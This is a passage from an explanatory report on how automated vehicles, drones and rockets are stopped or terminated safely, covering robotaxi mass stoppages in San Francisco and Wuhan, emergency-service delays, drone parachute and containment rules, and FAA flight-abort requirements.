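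The operator's powers vary by country. In Germany, the stopped car sends the operator possible manoeuvres to approve, and the operator must suggest another if the car signals that it needs one. In Switzerland, if the car can't move away by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. The Swiss rule avoids the danger of losing a radio link halfway across a motorway, but it may leave the car in a dangerous place until someone arrives.

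In principle, the operator should move the car if doing so is less risky than leaving it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car stopped in a traffic lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit each minute and that a recovery truck will take 40 minutes. The risk of leaving the car there is about 1 in 250. Moving it slowly to the shoulder is safer if the chance of a crash on the way, plus the risk of waiting on the shoulder, is below 1 in 250. If the truck is four minutes away, that combined risk must be below about 1 in 2,500. A real operator would not have such numbers.

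The operator often has poor information. Kröger and Brettin point out that it comes mainly from the stopped car's own sensors, which may be the part that failed. The operator may also be watching several cars, and may suddenly have to make a difficult decision after hours with nothing to do. Kröger and Brettin find it paradoxical that a technology meant to remove human error leaves the hardest decisions to a human. It may be safer to leave even a fully working car on the shoulder, because merging from a standstill into fast traffic is dangerous.

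To explore how such events might unfold, they held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. The group took five reasons for a stop, including a failed power supply, and asked a series of yes-or-no questions about what could happen next. In most of the resulting scenarios, the car reached a minimal risk condition safely. In some, it kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many ended with the car returning to the road for a short distance, sometimes with a partly defective driving system and the operator responsible for the result. The exercise identified situations that manufacturers need to plan for, but it can't show how common those situations are because the experts assigned no probabilities.

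Kröger and Brettin question whether a car should stop if stopping would leave it in a dangerous position that nobody can resolve. They suggest that it could instead drive a little further, slowly if necessary, to a better place. More radically, they propose keeping automated cars off any road where a minimal risk manoeuvre might end in an unacceptable position, even if the cars normally have no trouble driving there. This would protect other road users before anything went wrong, but it could rule out long stretches of motorway without a shoulder, where an automated car might be safer than a tired human driver.

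Their analysis covers only privately owned cars. In a fleet, many cars may stop at once, and Kröger and Brettin note that the shoulder may not have enough room for all of them.

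## Stopped robotaxis that block roads and emergency services

Drivers can usually steer around one driverless car stopped in a city lane, but if a hundred stop within an hour, they may block some streets completely, and the company may not have enough staff to deal with them all. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had this problem in San Francisco in December 2025. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a similar failure in Wuhan, China, three months later.

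### Why many stops at once are more dangerous

Mechanical faults usually stop cars one at a time. If each of 1,000 cars has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck at any given moment, one car is stuck on average, and there is practically no chance that 100 are stuck at once. But a single event can stop many cars in a fleet, because they run the same software, use the same mobile networks and rely on the same remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that several companies told the office they often design their cars to stop, typically at the side of the road, if they can't reach remote staff in time. A network failure could therefore stop every car that needed help at the time.

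Robotaxis that stop for the same reason also tend to stop in the same places. When traffic signals go dark, they stop at junctions, where a single car can hold up traffic from several directions. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped close together and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Crews sent to recover the cars can get stuck in the same jam.

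The stopped cars then have to wait for help. Suppose 100 cars stop at once, ten staff are on duty and each car takes one person 15 minutes. The staff free ten cars every 15 minutes, so the last cars move after 150 minutes. The cars block the road for an average of 82.5 minutes each, or 8,250 minutes in total. That is 550 times the 15 minutes that a single car blocks the road if it gets help immediately.

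| Cars stopped | Staff | Minutes per car | Last car moves after | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 150 minutes | 82.5 minutes |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 minutes | 27.5 minutes |

Staff can shorten the most dangerous waits by starting with the car blocking an ambulance, but someone has to tell them which car it is. A command that releases many cars at once would help more than extra staff, provided the cars can still drive.

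Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends them a question, and its driving software can use or reject the answer. Only the US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

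One remote agent for 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, but if agents are normally busy half the time, a queue starts to grow once requests more than double. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge each could handle. No federal standards govern remote assistance.

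### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced this check out of caution during its early deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests eventually came in faster than staff could answer them.

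Two documents filed with a state regulator describe what happened that evening. One is Waymo's own account (2026). The other is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
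| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic, and have to move it | SFMTA |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move the car | SFMTA |
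| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about another car, which is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance | Both |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already stuck at junctions.

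SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes the true numbers were higher, because its staff were busy running the service and didn't record every case.

By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside assistance. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, crews had to retrieve it. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) puts the retrievals at 63. It also states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

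The stop count is a poor measure of the harm. Waymo points out that it includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind another stopped vehicle, and that a specialist would have to review each stop to know whether the car had needed help. A two-minute stop also counts the same as a two-hour stop. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

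Neither Waymo's answer about the blackout nor the city's comments mention a collision or injury caused by a stopped car, though that doesn't prove there were none. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

Some of the causes are also unclear. Waymo did not explain why requests surged at about 5 p.m., around sunset and five hours after the first signals failed. It attributed the long waits to the number of requests, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which could have slowed contact between the cars and the staff.

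Koopman, quoted by Fortune, called the episode a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him, since Waymo kept accepting rides for almost an hour after the backlog began. But the two are hard to separate here, because Waymo had programmed the cars to depend on answers that its staff could not give in time.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A Waymo director explained at a hearing that the company can also tell the whole fleet that a region has lost power, so that cars there don't need to contact an agent before crossing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue much more than hiring a few extra agents would, but people crossing a dark junction lose whatever protection the human check gave them. Waymo did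 not tell the regulator how often an agent had stopped a car from making an unsafe crossing, so nobody outside the company can say how much protection that was.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan failure seems to have begun in Baidu's own system. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that 100 or more cars had stopped.

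The stop also put passengers at risk, since they could be hit from behind if they stayed in the stationary car and had to cross the road on foot if they left. They could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported that some passengers spent nearly two hours inside.

Police said nobody was injured. Caixin Global's page also mentions minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, but only in a digest labelled as AI-generated, so those details need better confirmation.

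The day after the failure, police were still investigating the cause, and Baidu had not immediately replied to Reuters. "System failure" could mean a faulty software update, a lost connection or a crashed server, and each would need a different fix. In their account, police also didn't explain why the cars stopped in the road instead of pulling over, or say how long the last of them stayed there. If remote staff could not restart the cars, a worker had to go to each one, and the trip alone could easily take longer than the 15 minutes in the example above.

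### Delays to ambulances and fire crews

A single stopped robotaxi can delay an ambulance. At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin, Texas, and three people were killed. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes footage of a Waymo car stopped across the road, temporarily blocking emergency vehicles from the scene. A police officer arrived shortly afterwards and moved it. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the car delayed an ambulance by a few minutes. Land Line does not report whether the delay harmed any of the injured.

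According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct a stopped robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. A firefighter dealing with the car can't fight the fire or treat anyone, so the obstruction can do harm even after the emergency vehicle has arrived.

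The incident survey by Tandon and colleagues shows how varied these failures are. Five of the 11 entries in its table come from a 2024 hearing in California, and the rest come from news reports, a court case and a city agency. In one entry, robotaxis pulled over during severe weather in Austin, as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. In another, a food-delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine. Some entries do not involve stopping, such as one about a car that drove away from police officers.

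A survey based on public reports over-represents incidents that someone filmed or complained about. It would miss a car that blocked an ambulance on an empty street at night if the crew never reported it. It may also give too much weight to San Francisco, where officials and journalists watch robotaxis closely. Tandon and colleagues still make a good case for teaching cars to recognise police gestures and emergency scenes, since a single well-documented failure is enough to show the need.

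The survey does not measure how much harm the delays caused, although it refers to "significant damage". SFMTA says the effect of the San Francisco stops on emergency services is difficult to measure because dispatchers keep records to run the service, not to assess robotaxis. The blackout also slowed everyone down and increased demand, with the fire department receiving 801 calls in 24 hours, 58% above its daily average.

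To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare patients whose ambulance encountered a stopped robotaxi with similar patients whose ambulance did not. They would need many such cases, because a 40-minute delay could be fatal for someone in cardiac arrest but make little difference to someone with a sprained wrist. The city's account doesn't include the outcome for the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

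### New rules and demands from regulators

On 8 July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to developers of driverless cars, describing a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flares and flashing lights (NHTSA, 2026). The agency says such scenes are not rare edge cases, and calls the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. Treating this inability as a design fault closes part of the gap that Koopman and Widen found in safety standards that cover only malfunctions.

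In the letter, NHTSA told companies to concentrate resources on the problem and promised to meet with them by the end of July to hear their solutions. It set no deadline for a fix and no test that a car must pass, but it warned that it would use its enforcement powers against companies that left significant safety concerns unaddressed.

EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, and will supervise fleets more closely, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there. Officials will be able to withdraw a company's licence, but the plans will help only as far as companies can carry them out during a real surge.

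California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also mark out an electronic zone that robotaxis must avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. A company that violates the rules can have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

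These limits address specific failures in San Francisco. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold; under the new rule, a person should answer within 30 seconds. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. on the day of the blackout, the city messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the Grant Avenue fire, but at 5:53 a dispatcher was still on hold about a blocked street.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to the car's departure. A car that has lost its connection may never receive the instruction, and one stuck in a jam can't carry it out. For those cases, the rules also require companies to give emergency crews a way to override the car manually. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that companies must explain how to remove a vehicle from the road and support training for the crews. This backup is useful, but it leaves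 part of the work to the people whom the stopped car has already delayed. At the San Francisco hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that companies relied too much on emergency workers to remove their cars.

San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that scale with their fleets, to consult the city about those plans and to rehearse them on request. A plan that worked for 300 cars could fail with 3,000, even if each car had become more reliable. Waymo told the state regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the agency's rulemaking needed to address.

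California also divides responsibility between two agencies. The motor vehicles department decides whether driverless cars are safe on public roads, while the California Public Utilities Commission regulates them as a passenger service. On 14 August, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout, that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff set the protest aside because their review covered only Waymo's passenger safety plan, and they referred questions about road safety to the motor vehicles department.

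The staff had first asked Waymo for more information about rider safety during major disruptions, and Waymo's reply also described measures to protect the public. New features in the passenger plan include a tool that lets support staff arrange another Waymo ride when a trip is interrupted. This helps the passenger, but people stuck behind the first car still have to wait for someone to move it.

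### What crash rates leave out

The main argument for accepting these disruptions is that driverless cars may prevent crashes. In the filing for its California expansion, Waymo claims that its data already shows a safety benefit where it operates, based on comparing its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets. Waymo made this comparison itself, and it excludes motorways, where a stationary car is most dangerous. Supporters of the expansion, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, also said it could reduce collisions and impaired driving.

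Waymo had 7.1 collisions per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, up 0.9 from the previous quarter, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, an unofficial summary of California filings. That would be roughly seven collisions per million miles, assuming about ten miles of driving per ride, the average implied by Waymo's national figures for February 2026. The rate alone isn't enough to judge whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers, because it counts a scraped bumper the same as a serious injury and people often don't report minor collisions.

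Even a reliable comparison of crash rates would leave out most of the harm described here. The 40-minute ambulance delay would not count as a crash, and the passengers' two hours in a stationary car in Wuhan would not count unless another vehicle hit them. If a driver swerved around a stopped robotaxi and struck a cyclist, the crash might appear in the cyclist's and driver's records but not in the robotaxi company's.

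Robotaxis can also benefit bystanders, since pedestrians are safer if the cars on the street hit fewer people. But the patients who wait longer for an ambulance may not be the people who benefit, and the delays are likely to come when emergency services are already stretched. An average over a year of ordinary driving is weak evidence of how a fleet would behave after an earthquake, when roads, power and phone networks could all fail at once.

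To weigh the two effects, analysts would need records of how long each robotaxi stopped, where, and whom it delayed. The state regulator receives detailed reports on stops, but San Francisco can't see them because Waymo claims they are confidential. Waymo first withheld the totals for the blackout, then released them voluntarily, stating that this did not waive its confidentiality claim over future reports.

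## Ending the flight of a drone or rocket

*Flight termination* means deliberately ending a flight to keep the aircraft away from people or airspace. A stopped robotaxi can stay in the road until somebody moves it, but a drone has to come down before its battery runs out, and a rocket falls once its engines stop. The aircraft or its wreckage has to land somewhere, so whoever designs the system also chooses which people to put at risk.

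### When a drone loses its link

If a drone loses its radio link to the pilot, it typically hovers for a few seconds in case the link comes back. If it doesn't, the drone climbs to a preset height and flies back to its take-off point. If it can't get there, perhaps because its battery is low or it has lost its satellite position, it lands where it is. The last resort is termination, in which the pilot or a separate device on board cuts the motors. The details vary between models, and operators can change many of the settings.

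Each step puts different people at risk. Hovering keeps the risk over one spot but drains the battery. The return flight may pass over people who were not under the planned route, and the preset height may be too low to clear a new crane. An automatic landing could end on a road or in a playground.

Cutting the motors keeps the drone out of other airspace or away from a crowd, but endangers whoever is underneath. Suppose a drone less than a metre across is drifting from a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre towards an outdoor concert with one person per square metre. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, gives 8 square metres as the standard *critical area* (the area of ground where a crash could kill someone) for a drone of that size. On average, that area would contain 0.016 people in the suburb and eight at the concert. If the crash hurts everyone in the area, cutting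 the motors over the suburb does less harm on average when the drone would otherwise have more than a 1 in 500 chance of coming down on the crowd.

The German ethics commission's ban on transferring harm to uninvolved people doesn't settle this case. The people in the suburb would be safe if the drone flew on, but the concertgoers are equally uninvolved. The same problem arises near an airport, where the drone is less likely to hit anything but a collision could kill everyone on an airliner.

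### Impact energy

Without air resistance, a falling drone gains energy equal to its mass times gravitational acceleration times the height it falls. A 4 kg drone that falls 100 metres would gain 4 × 9.81 × 100, or about 3,900 joules, and hit the ground at 44 metres per second. Drag would reduce both figures. If a parachute limits the drone's speed to 5 metres per second, its energy at impact is half its mass times its speed squared, or 50 joules, about one-eightieth of the energy without drag.

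US rules for small drones, in Part 107 of the eCFR, define four categories of flight over people.

| Category | Requirement for the drone | Flight over people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs no more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) | Allowed, but sustained flight over an open-air crowd requires remote identification |
| 2 | Injures a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) | Same as Category 1 |
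| 3 | Injures a person less severely than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) | Never over open-air crowds, and elsewhere only under the conditions below |
| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | Allowed within its approved operating limits, with the same condition for crowds as Category 1 |

Remote identification means the drone broadcasts its identity and position. Drones in the first three categories also must not have exposed blades that would cut skin.

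The 4 kg drone carries 50 joules under its parachute, which is more than either limit, but it could still qualify because the limits apply to the severity of the injury rather than the drone's own energy. A drone that bends or breaks on impact may transfer only part of its energy to the person it hits. A rigid 4 kg drone that transferred all of its energy would have to descend slower than about 4.1 metres per second to meet the Category 3 limit, or 2.7 to meet the Category 2 limit. Without a parachute, it would reach the Category 3 limit of 34 joules after falling less than a metre.

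A Category 3 drone may fly over a closed or restricted site if everyone there has been warned that it may pass overhead. The warning lets people take cover, but the operator does not need their consent. Elsewhere, the drone may not stay above anyone unless that person is taking part in the flight, or is under a roof or in a parked vehicle that gives reasonable protection.

### What a parachute can and cannot do

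If a parachute takes two seconds to open, a drone falling from a hover drops about 20 metres first, so the parachute does little to protect people below a drone at rooftop height.

A parachute changes who is at risk. Ignoring drag, a drone without one falls 100 metres in about 4.5 seconds. With a parachute that slows it to 5 metres per second, the fall takes about 20 seconds, in which a wind of 10 metres per second would carry it about 200 metres. People directly underneath are safer, but the drone may come down on a road it would otherwise have missed. People downwind are still better off being hit by a slow drone than by a fast one, and they have more time to notice it.

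### Credit for parachutes in SORA

European regulators assess many riskier drone flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. It comes from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator starts with a ground risk class based on the drone's size and the number of people below. Measures that reduce the danger can lower the class, which reduces what the operator has to prove about the drone and its crew.

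SORA uses the label M2 for measures that soften a drone's impact or shrink the critical area. Before giving any credit for them, it assumes that most impacts on people are lethal, according to UK CAA's *M2*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator. Besides parachutes, the guidance lists bodies that break apart easily, rotors that keep spinning to slow the fall, and deliberately stalling a drone so that it comes down slowly and steeply.

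The critical area grows tenfold with each size class listed by EASA.

| Largest dimension of the drone | Critical area |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 metre | 8 m² |
| Up to 3 metres | 80 m² |
| Up to 8 metres | 800 m² |
| Up to 20 metres | 8,000 m² |
| Up to 40 metres | 80,000 m² |

A parachute system of medium robustness lowers the ground risk class by one point, according to sUAS News' *What is your type* (2023). One way to qualify for this reduction is to show that the parachute makes the critical area no larger than that of the next smaller size class. For a three-metre drone, the critical area would have to shrink from 80 square metres to 8. Over the suburb in the earlier example, the average number of people in that area would fall from 0.16 to 0.016.

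A manufacturer can instead show that the impact is less likely to kill. EU Drone Port's *EASA MoC M2 drone parachute certification*, a commercial guide, gives a target of less than a 10% chance of a fatal injury, commonly demonstrated with an impact energy below 175 joules. The 4 kg drone at 50 joules would pass that test easily, though it might fail the American ones, because the European test concerns deaths while the American limits also rule out many survivable injuries. EASA accepts that a fatality may still occur with medium robustness.

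The applicant must show that the device softens the impact, that it works reliably when the drone is out of control, and that it adds no new risk to people. For example, a parachute that opens by mistake can bring down a drone that was flying normally. EASA applies stricter criteria to high-robustness devices because they lower the risk class further, which relaxes more of the requirements for the rest of the drone.

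### Keeping the drone inside its area

*Containment* means keeping a drone inside the area where its operator has permission to fly. It protects neighbouring areas, which may have many more people in them than the area under the planned route. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) makes containment a separate step from reducing the risk on the ground.

Flight termination requires a margin, called the ground risk buffer in SORA, around the flight area. A drone flying at 15 metres per second at a height of 100 metres travels about 68 metres further after its motors stop, ignoring drag. If the device that cuts the motors takes a second to respond, the buffer must be another 15 metres wider. A parachute protects people on the ground but can make containment harder, because wind drift may require a much wider buffer.

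SORA 2.5, which JARUS published in May 2024, has three levels of containment: low, medium and high. The European Union's guidance at the time had only two, basic and enhanced. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a proposal for an alternative way to comply with the EU guidance, would keep those two levels but use criteria in line with SORA 2.5 to decide which flights need enhanced containment.

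EASA notes that the termination function usually triggers or includes the parachute. This avoids the worst combination, in which the motors stop but the parachute does not open. But if the shared trigger fails, the drone may fly out of its area and eventually crash without a parachute.

### The proposed US rule for longer flights

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that operators would need robust communications coverage, particularly for handling lost links, and would have to keep their drones at or below 400 feet. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that limits would tighten as population density rises, across five categories, and that drones could not fly over large open-air gatherings.

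The proposal would shift some risk to pilots. An aircraft with people on board would sometimes have to give way to drones if it didn't broadcast its position electronically, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. This requirement would not apply near airports or over the most densely populated areas. A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time to avoid it, especially one that has lost its link and is flying home on a new course. The FAA reopened public comments on the issue in January 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs has been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

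### When a rocket needs an abort system

A rocket carries far more fuel than a drone and can travel hundreds of kilometres off course. Under US rules, *flight abort* covers any deliberate early end to a rocket's flight, from a pilot choosing another landing site to explosives that destroy the vehicle. Flight abort is one of three ways to meet § 450.101(c), the FAA's requirement for accidents that could hurt many people at once. The others are to keep conditional expected casualties within 0.001 or to show that the vehicle is reliable enough.

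The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) explains that the agency adds this test to the ordinary casualty limits because people are less willing to accept one accident that hurts ten people than ten accidents that each hurt one, even though the total number hurt is the same.

The test applies in *uncontrolled areas*, which FAA (2024) defines as land not controlled by the operator, the launch site, a neighbouring site or anyone else by agreement. If an operator relies on flight abort, § 450.108 in the eCFR bases the equipment standard on how bad a failure could be.

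| Average number of people hurt if the failure happens | Abort system required |
|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | One that meets the general standard for safety-critical systems |
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable one |

The operator must calculate these averages as if the vehicle had no abort system. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance on complying with the rule, lets operators assume that a highly reliable system works 99.9% of the time. If a failure would hurt two people on average and a successful abort would hurt nobody, the system lowers that average to 0.002. A real abort still drops debris, so the true figure would be higher.

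To keep hazards out of protected areas, the older rules for expendable rockets required a highly reliable abort system on every guided launch rather than grading the equipment in this way, according to *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort*, an FAA paper on the new approach. Under the current rules, operators may still choose to keep all dangerous debris out of uncontrolled areas, which spares them part of the analysis, but they can't do so if the planned route crosses such an area.

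### From tracking to destruction

An abort system continually measures the rocket's position and velocity and uses them to calculate the *instantaneous impact point*, the place where the rocket would hit the ground if its thrust stopped at that moment. The system compares this point, along with other measurements such as height and direction, with limits the operator set before launch. If the rocket crosses a limit, the system must end the flight by shutting down the engines or setting off explosives.

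The impact point can be far ahead of the rocket. If a rocket's engines stopped when it was 30 kilometres up, climbing at 1,000 metres per second and moving sideways at the same speed, it would land about 230 seconds later and about 230 kilometres away, ignoring the air and the curve of the Earth. A one-second delay in stopping the engines could add 20 metres per second of sideways speed, which would move the impact point about 4.6 kilometres further.

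To set the limits, analysts estimate a *debris footprint*, the area that will contain all the dangerous pieces with at least 97% confidence. An area that contained only 97% of the pieces would be too small, because three out of 100 could land outside it. They then widen the footprint to allow for pieces that bounce or roll, and for explosions on the ground. Under FAA guidance, they can treat a piece as hazardous to people on the ground if it has at least 11 foot-pounds of energy, the same figure as in the Category 2 drone rule. For aircraft, the threshold can be a fragment weighing one gram.

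Analysts then move the limits inwards to allow for delay. Hardware usually adds less than a second, but a human safety officer can take longer, especially if the rocket looked normal until it failed. Training can teach officers to act before the rocket crosses the limit.

### Deciding when not to abort

The rule in § 450.108 against aborts that raise the public's collective risk can delay the destruction of a rocket. For example, if a rocket goes off course while its debris would land on a town, the system may have to wait until the debris would land in the sea. FAA guidance also advises against placing limits where an abort would drop debris on a busy shipping lane or air corridor if other limits would work. An operator should choose the place where an abort would do the least harm, even if the harm would still be within the legal limit at a later point.

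Some limits let a rocket cross only if it is working normally. Before a rocket flies over a populated continent, the system checks measurements such as engine pressure and acceleration. If the readings are abnormal, the rocket has to come down first, usually in the ocean. A false abnormal reading would therefore destroy a rocket that might have crossed safely.

Lost tracking data is harder to handle, because the rocket may be flying normally with a broken transmitter or heading for a city. The system can start a countdown based on the rocket's last known state and abort the flight if no data returns before it ends. The countdown should end before the rocket could reach a point where aborting would be too late. If debris would already threaten a populated area when the data disappears, the guidance recommends waiting until a rocket flying normally would have passed that area.

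A rocket can also work properly but fly in the wrong direction, usually because of a software input error. The guidance cites an Ariane 5 that launched on the wrong heading in January 2018. It recommends letting such a rocket continue if the flight can still achieve something useful and the risk to the public on the new path is within the normal limit. Destroying the rocket would certainly create debris, even though the flight might otherwise have harmed no one.

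As a rocket nears orbit, operators can disable its abort system if the flight can still achieve something useful, an abort would not materially reduce the risk, and no especially failure-prone step remains. Disabling the system also prevents an accidental command from scattering debris in orbit.

### The Space Shuttle and the people on board

The Space Shuttle's system for protecting the public put its crew at risk. The two solid-fuel boosters carried explosives that a safety officer on the ground could set off by radio. The orbiter, where the astronauts sat, carried no explosives of this kind, but the crew would almost certainly have died if the officer had destroyed the boosters while they were still attached. The crew had no practical way to escape while the boosters were burning, and nobody could switch them off.

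*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986. Its boosters flew on out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them with the explosive charges about 37 seconds later. All seven astronauts died, but the charges did not cause their deaths, because the boosters had already separated. No officer ever had to destroy a Shuttle that was still intact.

One argument for such a system is that the astronauts had consented to the risk, while people in the towns along the Florida coast had not. Another is that a crash in a town could kill many more than seven people. But the officer would have had to kill the seven astronauts for certain to prevent deaths that were only probable.

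Current US limits still cover only the public, and FAA guidance leaves people on board out of the risk figures for flight abort. Operators may also use an abort system to protect a crew, but the rule doesn't cover that purpose. The guidance allows a deliberate delay so that part of the vehicle, possibly a crew capsule, can escape before an abort. If the engines kept firing during a two-second delay, the impact point in the earlier example would move about nine kilometres. The operator would therefore have to set the limits further from populated areas to allow for the delay.

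### Starship, April 2023

SpaceX first flew its full-size, two-stage Starship rocket on 20 April 2023 from the coast of South Texas, with nobody on board. Several engines failed, and the rocket lost height and began to tumble over the Gulf. Its automatic safety system fired explosives to destroy it, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds more, a delay SpaceX called unexpected.

People on ships and aircraft near the hazard areas were the most exposed to the late break-up. If a working engine had been steering the rocket toward the coast, a 40-second delay could have brought residents within range too. Under the FAA's guidance, the delay lasts until the abort has taken effect, such as when the impact point stops moving, so firing the explosives on time was not enough.

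The launch itself created a separate hazard for people on land. The engines broke up the concrete pad, and dust and sand fell on Port Isabel, several miles away. Nobody reported an injury. The FAA closed the accident investigation in September 2023 with 63 corrective actions for SpaceX, which included redesigning the pad and further analyzing and testing the safety system. SpaceX strengthened and requalified that system before the next flight.

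### Starship, January 2025

On 16 January 2025, Starship's upper stage failed more than eight minutes after launch, when it was travelling far faster than in the 2023 accident. Debris from its break-up fell near the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory southeast of the Bahamas. SpaceX reported that the safety system had triggered automatically and that the vehicle broke up as designed. At that speed, pieces of an exploding rocket can spread over hundreds of kilometres, so even a working abort system could not keep them all away from bystanders.

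Falling debris put airline passengers and islanders at risk. The FAA activated a debris response area, a zone that controllers close only if a launch goes wrong, and held aircraft outside it or on the ground. Several crews asked to divert because they were running low on fuel. One reason to keep such a zone closed is that light fragments fall slowly. At 10 metres per second, a piece takes nearly 17 minutes to fall 10 kilometres. Minor property damage was reported on the islands, but no injuries were.

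SpaceX traced the failure to unexpectedly strong vibration, which caused propellant leaks and a fire. It added vents and a system that flushes the affected compartment with nitrogen, but still lost the next upper stage in March 2025, which again disrupted air traffic. Before the following flight, in May, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the zone closed to aircraft in advance and required SpaceX to launch outside the busiest travel hours. Airlines can plan a route around a zone closed in advance and load enough fuel for it, whereas a crew that learns of falling debris in mid-flight has only the fuel already on board.

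## Ejection seats, remote weapons and self-disarming mines

A safety officer can destroy a runaway rocket before it reaches a town, but a fighter pilot who ejects usually leaves behind an aircraft that nobody on the ground can steer or destroy. Remote weapons and landmines also stay close to other people while keeping soldiers at a distance. Those people's safety depends on how the machine behaves when no operator is near it.

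### Two jets that flew on without their pilots

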